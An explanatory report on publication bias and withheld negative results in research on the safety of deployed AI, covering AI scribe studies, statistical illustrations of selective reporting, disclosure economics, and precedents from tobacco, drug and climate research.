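# Publication bias and suppressed negative results in research on the safety of deployed AI

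## What goes missing from the evidence on deployed AI, and how

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's result to influence whether anyone publishes it. If ten hospitals test a product and only the three with good results write them up, readers will think the product works better than it did across all ten. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied the problem for decades. It also affects deployment safety research, which covers the harms, failures and protective measures of AI systems already in use. A hospital's count of the mistakes in AI-drafted notes is one example. Much of this research comes from the companies that sell the systems, researchers they fund, or people who need a company's permission to collect data or to speak. A result can therefore go missing because it would hurt sales, as well as because an editor would find it uninteresting.

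### Are AI scribes safe?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Hospitals have adopted scribes very quickly, but when Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) examined a collection of new studies in *AI Scribes*, they could not find out whether scribes are safe. The studies gave fair support to the claim that scribes save time, but it remained unknown whether patients do better or worse when a scribe drafts the note than when it is written another way.

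A hospital can start by checking its own AI-drafted notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe over two months in 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts. In their ratings, 18% of these drafts left out something they would have included, and 11.5% contained something the software had made up. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. One such error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

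But a doctor who rates a draft has already noticed its errors, and the harder question concerns the other 7,189 notes. The vendor supplied figures on how much the doctors had edited, but for technical reasons it could break them down by note for only 960. The doctors had changed nothing in 143 of those. Some of the 143 drafts were no doubt fine, but the figures don't show how many were not.

A university can go further and run a randomised trial. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's scribe, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The design is strong, but the main outcome was time spent writing. The researchers learned about errors only by asking the doctors, who reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products.

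Outsiders without access to patients can still test AI scribes on simulated consultations. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two vendors' scribes on conversations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into the note, and the other carried 12. This result is useful and inexpensive to obtain, but it provides little evidence about how often such mistakes arise in a working clinic or whether a doctor would catch them.

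The most informative study of AI scribes would link each draft note to the recording, the doctor's edits and the patient's later outcomes, across many hospitals and before and after each software update. Hospitals hold the patients' records, but only the vendor is likely to hold editing data from all its customers. Others cannot easily substitute for the vendor. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in one medical group, relied on doctors auditing their own notes. It describes independent validation as difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products. Outside checkers also cannot count on finding the recordings, since scribes follow no common standard for handling audio, transcripts and notes, according to *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*.

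*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six prominent evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. Five systematically measured time or clinicians' satisfaction, but none systematically measured how well doctors and patients communicated, what happened to clinical reasoning, or whether the scribe worked equally well for patients of different languages and backgrounds. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so they do not represent the whole field. Ekstrom also warns that missing public figures do not prove that nobody took the measurements. A hospital reading these evaluations cannot tell whether an outcome was never measured or was measured and withheld.

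### Two meanings of "negative result"

Discussions of missing studies often refer to "negative results", a phrase that covers two different things. A null result shows no clear effect, whether the study looked for a harm or tested a protective measure. An unfavourable result could hurt the company whose product the researchers studied. The Los Angeles trial's result was both null and unfavourable, because doctors with Microsoft's scribe spent about as long writing as doctors without one. In *Addressing reporting biases*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for writing its medical reviews, Sterne, Egger and colleagues (2017) tell reviewers not to label results "positive" or "negative".

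Academic worry about missing studies began with null results. In 1959 Theodore Sterling went through 294 studies in psychology journals and found that 97.3% reported a statistically significant effect. Sterne and colleagues point out that such a count is only indirect evidence of missing studies, because nobody knows how many of the effects psychologists looked for were real. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists were right 97% of the time.

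Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, named the suspicion that null results go unpublished and gave its best-known illustration. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Suppose 100 teams look for an effect that does not exist. About five will get a significant result anyway. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, journals publish those five false alarms while the other 95 studies sit in file drawers. The file-drawer effect is publication bias that arises because people never submit or release finished studies. A hospital team contributes to it by finding no difference between scribe notes and typed notes and moving on without writing up the result.

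Companies have a commercial motive to withhold unfavourable results, which may include statistically striking ones. An unfavourable finding is therefore not the same as a null one, as four imaginary findings about an AI scribe show.

| Finding | Statistically | For the seller | Who has a motive to leave it unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors rise after a software update | Clear effect | Unfavourable | The company |
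| Scribe notes contain as many errors as typed notes | Null | Favourable | Academics, who expect little interest |
| A reminder to check the draft does not reduce errors | Null | Unfavourable | Both |
| The scribe shortens the working day | Clear effect | Favourable | Neither |

Companies that withhold evidence of harm make their products look safer than they are, while academics and journals that neglect studies finding no harm make those products look more dangerous than they are. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, because the strength of one doesn't depend on the strength of the other.

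Neither companies nor journals are keen to publish evidence that a safeguard failed, so the safeguards in published research will tend to look better than safeguards in general. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about social media in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had not worked.

### Where a study can be lost

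A study can disappear at several points before publication. Perhaps nobody commissions it, or somebody stops it early. The owners of the results may withhold some or all of them, or a contract may forbid publication. The researchers may never submit the paper, or a journal may reject it.

A study that nobody commissions leaves no record. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro think it likely that safety studies of AI scribes are not being commissioned, because many scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices and regulators do not demand safety evaluations. They also see "little commercial value" for vendors in publishing safety data. This is not strictly publication bias, since there is no result to influence publication, but it leaves the same gap in the evidence.

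A company that commissions a study can still steer its result. Design bias means choosing methods, measures or time spans that make a favorable result more likely, as a vendor would by testing its scribe only on short visits with a single English-speaking patient. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a real example from Twitter, now X, where researchers tested whether fact-checking notes written by users slow the spread of misleading posts. The researchers measured engagement with a post after a note was added and found a meaningful drop. But most of the sharing had happened before then, and counting all of it would have led them to a very different conclusion. Nobody hid anything in this case, and the choice of measure may have been innocent, which is part of why design bias is hard to police.

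A study may also stop before it is finished. A hospital might drop a pilot because too few doctors take part or because the early error counts look bad, and outsiders can't tell which.

Some finished studies are not published. This also happens outside companies, and it doesn't require bad faith. Sterne and colleagues describe a 1980 trial in which investigators gave heart-attack patients a drug for irregular heartbeat and saw more deaths among them. The investigators thought the deaths were a chance finding and did not publish at the time. Later research established that drugs of this class raise mortality, and publishing the trial would have helped doctors see this sooner.

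Selective outcome reporting means publishing a study but leaving out some of the outcomes it measured. This is harder to spot than withholding a whole study, because the published paper looks complete. A vendor would be doing this if it recorded writing time, errors and patients' complaints but published only the writing time.

Contracts can prevent researchers from publishing results they want to share. Under a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids a person to reveal specified information, an engineer who had counted a scribe's errors could not publish the count even after leaving the vendor. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, scientists at technology companies generally work under extensive nondisclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. Academics face restrictions too, though less often. Springer Nature's *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports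 on 1,489 researchers who had null results they thought worth sharing but had not tried to share. Of these, 9% were concerned that their institution or funder did not permit publication.

A far larger share of that group, 69%, expected journals to reject their work. They were partly right. Sterne and colleagues describe an experiment in which journal editors sent reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript, one with a positive finding and one with no difference. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, 97.3% of the time compared with 80.0%, but they still recommended the no-difference version in most cases. In the Springer Nature survey, 58% of those who had submitted a paper built mainly on null results said that a journal had accepted it, and 37% said that it had been rejected. The survey has no matching figure for positive results, and people who submit null results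 may have the better papers. Even so, when other researchers asked authors why a study had not appeared, the authors rarely mentioned rejection. Most often they said that the findings were not interesting enough. Much of the academic loss seems to happen before anyone submits a manuscript.

Preregistration and trial registries make some of these losses visible. To preregister a study, researchers file a dated plan of its questions, measures and analysis before they know the results. If a hospital stated in advance that it would report serious errors per thousand notes after three months, and its paper mentioned only time saved, readers could see that the error rate was missing. A trial registry is a public list where researchers enter studies before they begin, so anyone can see which studies have no reported results. The Los Angeles trial has an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American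 registry, so readers could have learned that it existed even if the researchers had published nothing.

Neither device reveals a study that nobody commissioned. A company can also get around preregistration, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, by trying out designs in private and then publicly registering the one that gave the answer it wanted.

### Good reasons to withhold

Studies can go unpublished without being suppressed. Recordings of medical consultations contain private information about patients, so a hospital should not post them. A detailed account of how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Some studies have too few cases or a measure that does not work, and publishing them in haste could cause a false alarm. A busy team may also not have the weeks it takes to write a paper.

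The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on conversations with current and former employees of the large AI developers. Its author is confident that these companies keep some safety research to themselves, but is much less sure why. The author thinks lack of time and the modest size of many advances probably explain most of it, but also lists less respectable possible motives, such as wanting to be known as the only safe company or to avoid drawing attention to an unsolved problem. The author rightly calls parts of the argument speculative, since outsiders who see only that nothing was published cannot tell whether the researchers lacked time or the company was protecting its reputation.

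Outsiders can ask how much of the missing evidence the stated reason justifies withholding. Privacy is a reason to withhold a recording, but Taylor and colleagues published error rates without exposing any patients. Security is a reason to withhold the wording of an attack, but usually not how often attacks succeed. Poor quality is a weaker reason than it sounds. In the heart trial, the investigators honestly judged that their result meant nothing, and they were wrong. Almost none of these reasons justifies hiding that a study took place.

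### How deployed AI differs from drugs

Most of what we know about missing studies comes from medicine, and AI products differ from drugs in ways that make the problem worse. One difference is that the seller holds the data. Independent doctors can give a drug to patients and watch what happens. With a recommendation algorithm or a chatbot, the seller routinely collects the record of what users saw and did, and keeps it on its own computers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal grounds for keeping it private. They add that the same companies have no obligation to share their research.

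The products also change. A vendor can replace the model inside a scribe from one week to the next, whereas a pill keeps its formula for decades, and Coiera and Fraile-Navarro doubt that rules written for "frozen technologies" can work for such products. A result published late may therefore describe software that is no longer in use. Sterne and colleagues cite HIV trials in the United States that appeared on average 4.3 years after the first patients enrolled if the results were significant, and after 6.5 years if they were negative. A drug is still sold after 6.5 years, so the late paper still matters to the people who take it. The doctors at Davis tested their scribe in the summer of 2024 and the results came out in April 2026, which is quick by medical standards but long enough for the vendor to have changed the software many times.

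Finally, no general rule requires anyone to register a study of an AI product before starting it. Some studies are listed in a public registry, as the Los Angeles trial is. But for most products, there is no list of started studies that a hospital could compare with the ones it can read.

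## How selective publication changes what the evidence seems to say

Without a list of all the studies that were started, readers can judge a product only by the published ones. How much this misleads them depends on who chose which studies to publish and by what rule. If the rule is simple, anyone can calculate the error.

### A small harm, reported two ways

Suppose that daily use of a companion chatbot makes people slightly lonelier. To test this, researchers assign 50 people at random to use the chatbot and 50 to go without, then give both groups a loneliness questionnaire. They divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This gives a standardised effect, which can be compared across studies that use different questionnaires. Suppose the true effect is 0.20, which researchers would usually call small. On a questionnaire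 with a standard deviation of 10 points, chatbot use would raise loneliness scores by an average of two points.

Each study recruits different people, so its estimate will differ from the true effect of 0.20. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. With 50 people in each group, it is about √(2/50) = 0.20, as large as the effect. If researchers ran the study many times, their estimates would form a bell curve centred on 0.20, with about two-thirds between 0 and 0.40.

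By convention, an estimate counts as significant evidence of harm only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means at least 0.392. Only about 17 studies in 100 would produce an estimate that high, and the other 83 would report no significant harm even though the harm is real.

Now suppose that journals publish only the 17. Their average follows from the formula for a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with one side cut off:

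average of the published studies = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ is the true effect, σ is the standard error and c is the cut-off for publication. The distance from the true effect to the cut-off, in standard errors, is a = (0.392 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.96. The share of the bell curve below the cut-off is Φ(a) = 0.831, so journals publish the remaining 0.169. The height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off is φ(a) = 0.252. Dividing 0.252 by 0.169 gives 1.49, so published studies overshoot the true effect by 1.49 standard errors on average. The average published effect is therefore 0.20 + 0.20 × 1.49, or about 0.50.

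A sponsor with the opposite preference releases only the 83 studies without a significant result. Their expected average effect is μ − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a) = 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.252 / 0.831, or about 0.14. (Fewer than two studies in a thousand would find a significant benefit, and the calculation ignores them.) Readers of the journals would think the chatbot raises loneliness by five points on the questionnaire, compared with 1.4 points for readers of the sponsor's releases.

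The sponsor's figure is nearer the truth, but every study behind it reports "no significant harm", so a reader who only counts these conclusions will think the chatbot is safe. Ten such studies have a combined standard error of about 0.06, so a reader who pooled their results would find a statistically significant harm more often than not.

The journals' filter is flawed in a different way, because the published average hardly depends on how much harm the chatbot does. If the chatbot did no harm, two or three studies in 100 would still find significant harm by chance, and their estimates would average 0.47. A reader who saw only the published average could not tell whether the chatbot was harmful.

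Larger studies help, though not in the same way against both filters.

| People per group | Standard error | Studies finding significant harm | Average if only those appear | Average if only the others appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With 800 people per group, only two studies in 100 would produce a non-significant result. Journals that filter out such results would therefore exclude almost nothing, and a sponsor who wanted to hide the harm would have to suppress the other 98 studies.

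In practice, some unwanted results do get published. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to classify the abstracts of about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles with statistics had abstracts that reported only null findings. They estimate that significant results are between 10 and 100 times as likely as null ones to enter the published record. Part of that gap arises because authors choose which of a paper's findings go into the abstract. Political science isn't AI research either, but the range is useful to try on the chatbot example. A tenfold preference for significant harm would give a published average of 0.38, and a hundredfold preference 0.48.

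The journals' exaggeration and the sponsor's understatement could cancel out only if both kinds of study appeared in their natural proportion of 17 to 83. If readers saw equal numbers of each, the average would be 0.32.

Researchers also choose the cut-off for statistical significance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two sets of studies of Meta's platforms. Meta's internal researchers, looking for benefits to well-being, accepted results with a p-value below 0.10. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.) Collaborations on possible harms around the 2020 American election used the usual 0.05 and also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who withdrew from the platform. Its p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the result missed the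 cut-off used for harms but would have met the one used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but holding harms to a stricter standard than benefits is a problem.

### The best of ten runs

A company can also mislead by reporting a single genuine result. Suppose a developer measures how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The true rate is 80%, but each test run draws a different sample of requests, so scores vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The developer does ten runs and reports only the highest score.

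Each run has about a 1 in 15 chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is about half. The highest of the ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so a developer who reports only that score would typically report 83%. A developer who tests several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and submits only the highest-scoring one benefits from chance in the same way.

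Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it grows slowly with the number of tries. The overstatement averages 0.85 standard deviations with three runs and about two with 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options differ in quality, because the option that scores highest is then more often the best one, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The best of ten runs of one chatbot will therefore be more exaggerated than the best of ten runs spread across ten very different chatbots.

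Choosing the lowest of ten results distorts the evidence even more in the loneliness example. The true effect and each study's standard error are both 0.20, so the lowest of ten results would average 0.20 − 1.54 × 0.20, or about −0.11. The company could publish a properly conducted trial in which a chatbot that makes people lonelier appears to make them less lonely.

The developer can easily correct for this by testing the winning version again on fresh requests and reporting the new score. An outsider who knows there were ten runs can at least discount the best one. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a more general discount, which combines each score with a prior judgement about what values are plausible. But a reader who sees only a score of 83%, and doesn't know how many runs came before it, has little basis for deciding how much to discount it.

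### What can outsiders infer from silence?

Sometimes outsiders know that a company finished a study and never released it. An example with invented rates shows what they can infer. Suppose that 30% of such studies are unfavourable, and that the company releases 90% of its favourable results and 20% of its unfavourable ones. Of 100 studies, it withholds 24 of the 30 unfavourable ones and 7 of the 70 favourable ones, so 24 of the 31 missing studies, or 77%, are unfavourable. Only 6 of the 69 published studies, about 9%, are unfavourable, compared with 30% of all the studies.

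An unreleased study is weaker evidence of an unfavourable result when the company also leaves favourable results unpublished for innocent reasons. If its staff are so busy that they write up only half of the favourable results, 35 favourable studies go unpublished alongside the 24 unfavourable ones, and the probability that an unreleased study is unfavourable is only 41%.

In theory, silence should be much more damning than this. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them. If the label promises "at least six",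 the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Withholding information never helps the seller, so the seller reveals everything.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from Kevin Smith's Stanford course, uses student grades to illustrate what economists call unravelling. In the example, students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing theirs. That lowers the silent group's average to 2.45, so more students reveal theirs, and this continues until only those with the lowest averages have nothing to gain by doing so.

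Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a sceptical buyer. Milgrom stated that the result requires the buyer to be able to check both the salesman's claims and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying what happens when the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has, but didn't study it himself.

The 77% figure assumed that outsiders knew the study existed, but with AI products they usually don't. Suppose they look at 500 products without knowing which ones have been studied. Companies have studied 100 of them, one study each, and release the results at the same rates as before, so 69 studies appear. Outsiders find no study for the other 431 products, of which 400 were never studied and 31 have a hidden result. Only 24 of the 431, about 6%, have a hidden unfavourable study, so finding no published study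 gives outsiders much less reason to suspect an unfavourable result than it did when they knew a study existed.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Smith gives in the lecture, is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no news.

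Suppose that vendors' safety scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, but that half of the vendors have never run a safety study. Under Smith's equations, vendors that have scores publish those above about 41 and withhold the rest. Unstudied products average 50 and withheld scores average about 21, so the silent group as a whole averages about 41, and a vendor whose product scored 5 can pass for one with a 41. If only a tenth of vendors had no study, the cut-off would fall to 24. If every vendor had one and buyers knew it, silence would not protect vendors with low scores.

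In the later paper *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied investors who have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The cut-off for disclosure falls steadily as that chance rises. Outsiders can thus put pressure on a company by learning that a study exists, even before they learn what it found. A public registry would show them which studies exist.

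A company can also hide part of its evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a seller with a disappointing trading record who presents a shorter one. An AI scribe vendor could do the same by publishing three good months of error logs and letting customers assume it had no other logs.

However, a seller's silence doesn't always mean its results are bad. If publishing is costly, sellers may withhold results that are respectable but not good enough to repay the expense. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings. Smith adds that managers often volunteer bad news, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. The unravelling argument gives a hospital reason to ask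 a vendor what studies it has run, but not to treat every unanswered question as an admission of bad results.

### Tilting a field without fraud

So far somebody has been choosing among finished results. A sponsor can also choose among researchers, and then leave them alone.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with the class of heart drug tested in the unpublished 1980 trial. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Others counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks, and by that measure the drugs did well. Drug companies funded researchers who counted irregular heartbeats. When one of them, Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous work, the companies cancelled his contracts. Those who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks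 and sat on government advisory panels. Their method became standard, even among researchers without company money. Then a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients.

Holman and Bruner do not accuse the funded researchers of changing their views for money. Morganroth, a leading one, held the same views before receiving company funding. To show that selection alone could produce the bias, they simulated 20 researchers deciding whether a drug is better than no treatment. In the simulation, patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. Each researcher's method is biased toward one option or the other by a random amount. A company funds extra experiments by any researcher whose method is biased strongly enough toward the drug. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement tends to copy the methods of the most productive colleagues.

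The simulated researchers are honest by design, and money never changes how they interpret their data. Even so, fairly small amounts of funding made the community much less likely to settle on the right answer. Funding did no harm when everyone started with the same method, because the company then had no differences in method to choose between.

Public funding made the bias worse when the agency funded the most productive researchers, because company money had made many of them productive. The community did better when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. That rule would be awkward to apply in practice, since a committee would have to disregard good papers by honest people.

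Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that technology companies can shift research in the same way. Many social media experiments ask people to take a short break from a platform and then measure how they feel. Polarisation or depression that built up over years may not reverse in a few weeks, so this method will tend to find little harm. A researcher may sincerely prefer it because it allows random assignment, and a company may be equally happy to fund it. The extent of this selection depends partly on how narrowly companies distribute their funding, which *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) set out to measure.

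A sponsor can mislead outsiders without influencing any researchers. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated scientists comparing a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers, who were initially sceptical of the new option, heard from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who shared genuine results, but only those in which the new option did badly. In many runs, the scientists correctly concluded that the new option was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

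The propagandist did best when the difference between the options was small, when each study was small, and when policymakers listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often made things worse if policymakers kept listening to the same number of them, because the propagandist then had more stray results to collect.

In another version, the propagandist runs the experiments and publishes only those that suit it. Suppose it runs 1,000 trials of an option that works 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the option. But if the propagandist calls each trial a separate study and publishes only the failures, readers see about 450 studies in which the option never worked. Splitting the trials this finely would fool nobody, but a platform that constantly runs experiments can get part of the same effect by dividing them by country, week or software version.

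People who try to be fair can also distort the evidence, though less severely. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round, the simulated policymakers were slower to accept the better option.

Unlike Grossman's apple buyers, these policymakers take each result at face value and never ask why that particular result reached them. The simulations therefore overstate the danger for a regulator who knows who is supplying the evidence. But even a suspicious regulator needs some idea of how many other results there were, and the propagandist has no reason to provide it.

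### Tests for missing studies

Statisticians have several ways to look for missing studies in the pattern of the published ones. The simplest is the funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If journals have rejected small studies with weak effects, one side of the funnel's wide end will have fewer studies than the other.

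Egger's test, from 1997, measures the lopsidedness. The analyst divides each effect by its standard error and plots the result against precision, which is one divided by the standard error. Without bias, the points should follow a line through zero. If small studies report inflated effects, the line will miss zero, and the test checks whether it misses by more than chance would explain.

Both methods work well for the academic filter in the loneliness example, where only significant harms appear. The average effect falls from 0.50 in small studies to 0.20 in large ones, and a plot with enough studies would show the drop. When the sponsor releases only non-significant results, the average falls from 0.14 to 0.08, and noise would hide that difference in a handful of studies. Neither method works if all the studies have 50 people per group, because they are then equally precise.

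P-curve analysis examines the distribution of p-values among significant results only. If there is no real effect, p-values below 0.05 should be spread evenly, with a fifth of them under 0.01. A real effect produces more very small ones. In principle, this can distinguish the harmless chatbot, whose published average was 0.47, from the harmful one, whose published average was 0.50. With 50 people per group and a true effect of 0.20, about 34% of the significant p-values would fall under 0.01. But in ten published studies, that means three or four such values, compared with two for a harmless chatbot, and the difference is too small to support a conclusion. P-curve also ignores non-significant results, so it cannot help when a sponsor releases only those.

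In a selection model, the analyst uses one equation for how effects vary between studies and another for how likely each kind of result is to be published, then estimates both together. If significant results are estimated to be ten times as likely to be published as null results, the analyst gives extra weight to the few published null results. With few studies, that correction may rest on one or two papers. Briggs and colleagues conclude from the formal work on such models that, when publication is selective, the published record alone can reveal only some features of the process that produced it. The models also need a rule for what gets published, usually based on the p-value, but a company's lawyers may apply quite different criteria.

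All of these methods work poorly when studies are few or dissimilar. In their Cochrane chapter, Sterne and colleagues advise against testing a funnel plot for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. Ekstrom's six evaluations of AI scribes would be too few even if they had all measured the same outcome. Small studies can also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias. A small trial of a chatbot might recruit heavy users, who really are harmed more, and the funnel plot would then look lopsided even though no study was missing.

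These tests also cannot detect a whole research programme that a company has kept to itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported a substantial fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts at once. The company had acted during a surge in hate speech in 2020 that later subsided across all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Facebook has dealt with hate speech since it began, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this was more likely the first remedy that seemed to work than the first the company tried. The tests cannot check this with only one published paper.

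## Sponsored research in tobacco, medicine and food, and what trial registries changed

In medicine and public health, researchers have compared thousands of company-funded studies with independent ones and read internal documents that lawsuits forced companies to release. For antidepressants, they also obtained a regulator's full list of trials and compared it with what journals had published.

### Tobacco money and passive smoking

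By 1986 the US Surgeon General had concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, but review articles continued to disagree about whether it was harmful. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 and examined how those that found no harm differed from the rest. Two assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have received industry money or participated in industry-sponsored activities.

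Of the 106 reviews, 31 had affiliated authors. Of those, 29 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful and two concluded that it is. Only 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors concluded that it is not harmful. None of the other factors examined, which were a review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, explained its conclusion.

In this study, 94% of affiliated reviews found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, so affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to find none. The study's best-known figure is an odds ratio of 88.4, which people often misread as "88 times as likely". Odds compare the number of cases where something happens with the number where it does not, and the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 for the rest. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is wide, from 16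 to 477, mainly because only two affiliated reviews found harm.

Even a gap this large could have arisen without money changing anyone's mind. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write, much as the drug company in Holman and Bruner's simulation funded researchers whose methods already suited it. In either case, the reviews would mislead an official who relied on them.

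In at least one case, documents show that a sponsored review's conclusion changed between draft and publication. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of a review that Philip Morris funded with the published version. The first draft treated second-hand smoke as an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Company executives sent comments, and the published review described the role of smoke after birth as less well established. The author and the evidence were the same, so the sponsor's comments are the obvious explanation for the change.

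That comparison was possible because American tobacco companies released millions of internal documents under legal settlements in 1998. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses the same archive to describe outright suppression. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German laboratory called INBIFO and appointed a Swedish university professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate its work. Rylander sent the findings to executives in the United States, who decided which ones to release. They held back studies suggesting that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, while the laboratory's published work included a study that linked lung cancer to green tea.

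The tobacco industry also withheld data from a study it did publish. A 1981 Japanese study had found more lung cancer among people exposed to second-hand smoke, and tobacco companies wanted to show that it had misclassified smokers as non-smokers. They paid for a new study in Japan, managed by a law firm, and an industry consultant published it as sole author in 1995. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators on the new study, had kept the data and did not know about the publication. Yano later showed that the paper had left out data that did not fit its conclusion, and that the full data led to a different one.

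Tobacco companies argued that independent reviews of passive smoking were unreliable because journals prefer statistically significant results. The concern is reasonable, and the same preference exaggerated the harm in the loneliness example. But when Bero and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 journal articles on passive smoking, 20% agreed with the industry that it was not harmful. Journals may have favoured findings of harm, but they still published articles that concluded otherwise.

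### When the findings were public and the company's view was not

Exxon's climate research resembles a case of suppression. In 2015 journalists found company memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes later evaluated the company's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. Most of the forecasts accurately predicted the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as those by universities and governments, according to the researchers' conference summary (2023). By the 1980s the company had a sound estimate of how much warming its products would cause.

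Yet Exxon had not hidden all of this research. *New study puts a number on what 'Exxon knew' decades ago* (2023) notes that the projections came from peer-reviewed papers as well as internal documents. The company misrepresented its own view of the evidence. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran describes public statements that exaggerated the uncertainty and criticised climate models while the company's own data indicated otherwise. A list of unpublished studies would have revealed only part of this.

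David Michaels, a professor of public health, described a similar case in the chemical industry at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). In 2002 West Virginia set a safe level for certain industrial chemicals in drinking water on the recommendation of a firm hired by DuPont. The level was 150 times the one DuPont considered safe internally.

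Internal documents are the best evidence that a company knew something and concealed it, but it is hard to estimate from them how common concealment is, because most became public through lawsuits or journalists' investigations. No similar archive exists for companies that behaved well, or for those that behaved badly but never went to court.

### Drugs, devices and drinks

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, is the largest source of estimates of how often sponsorship coincides with favorable results. It combines 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

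Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions that favoured it. If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, these ratios would mean favourable results in about 64% of sponsored studies and favourable conclusions in 67%. The difference is real but much smaller than the one in research on passive smoking.

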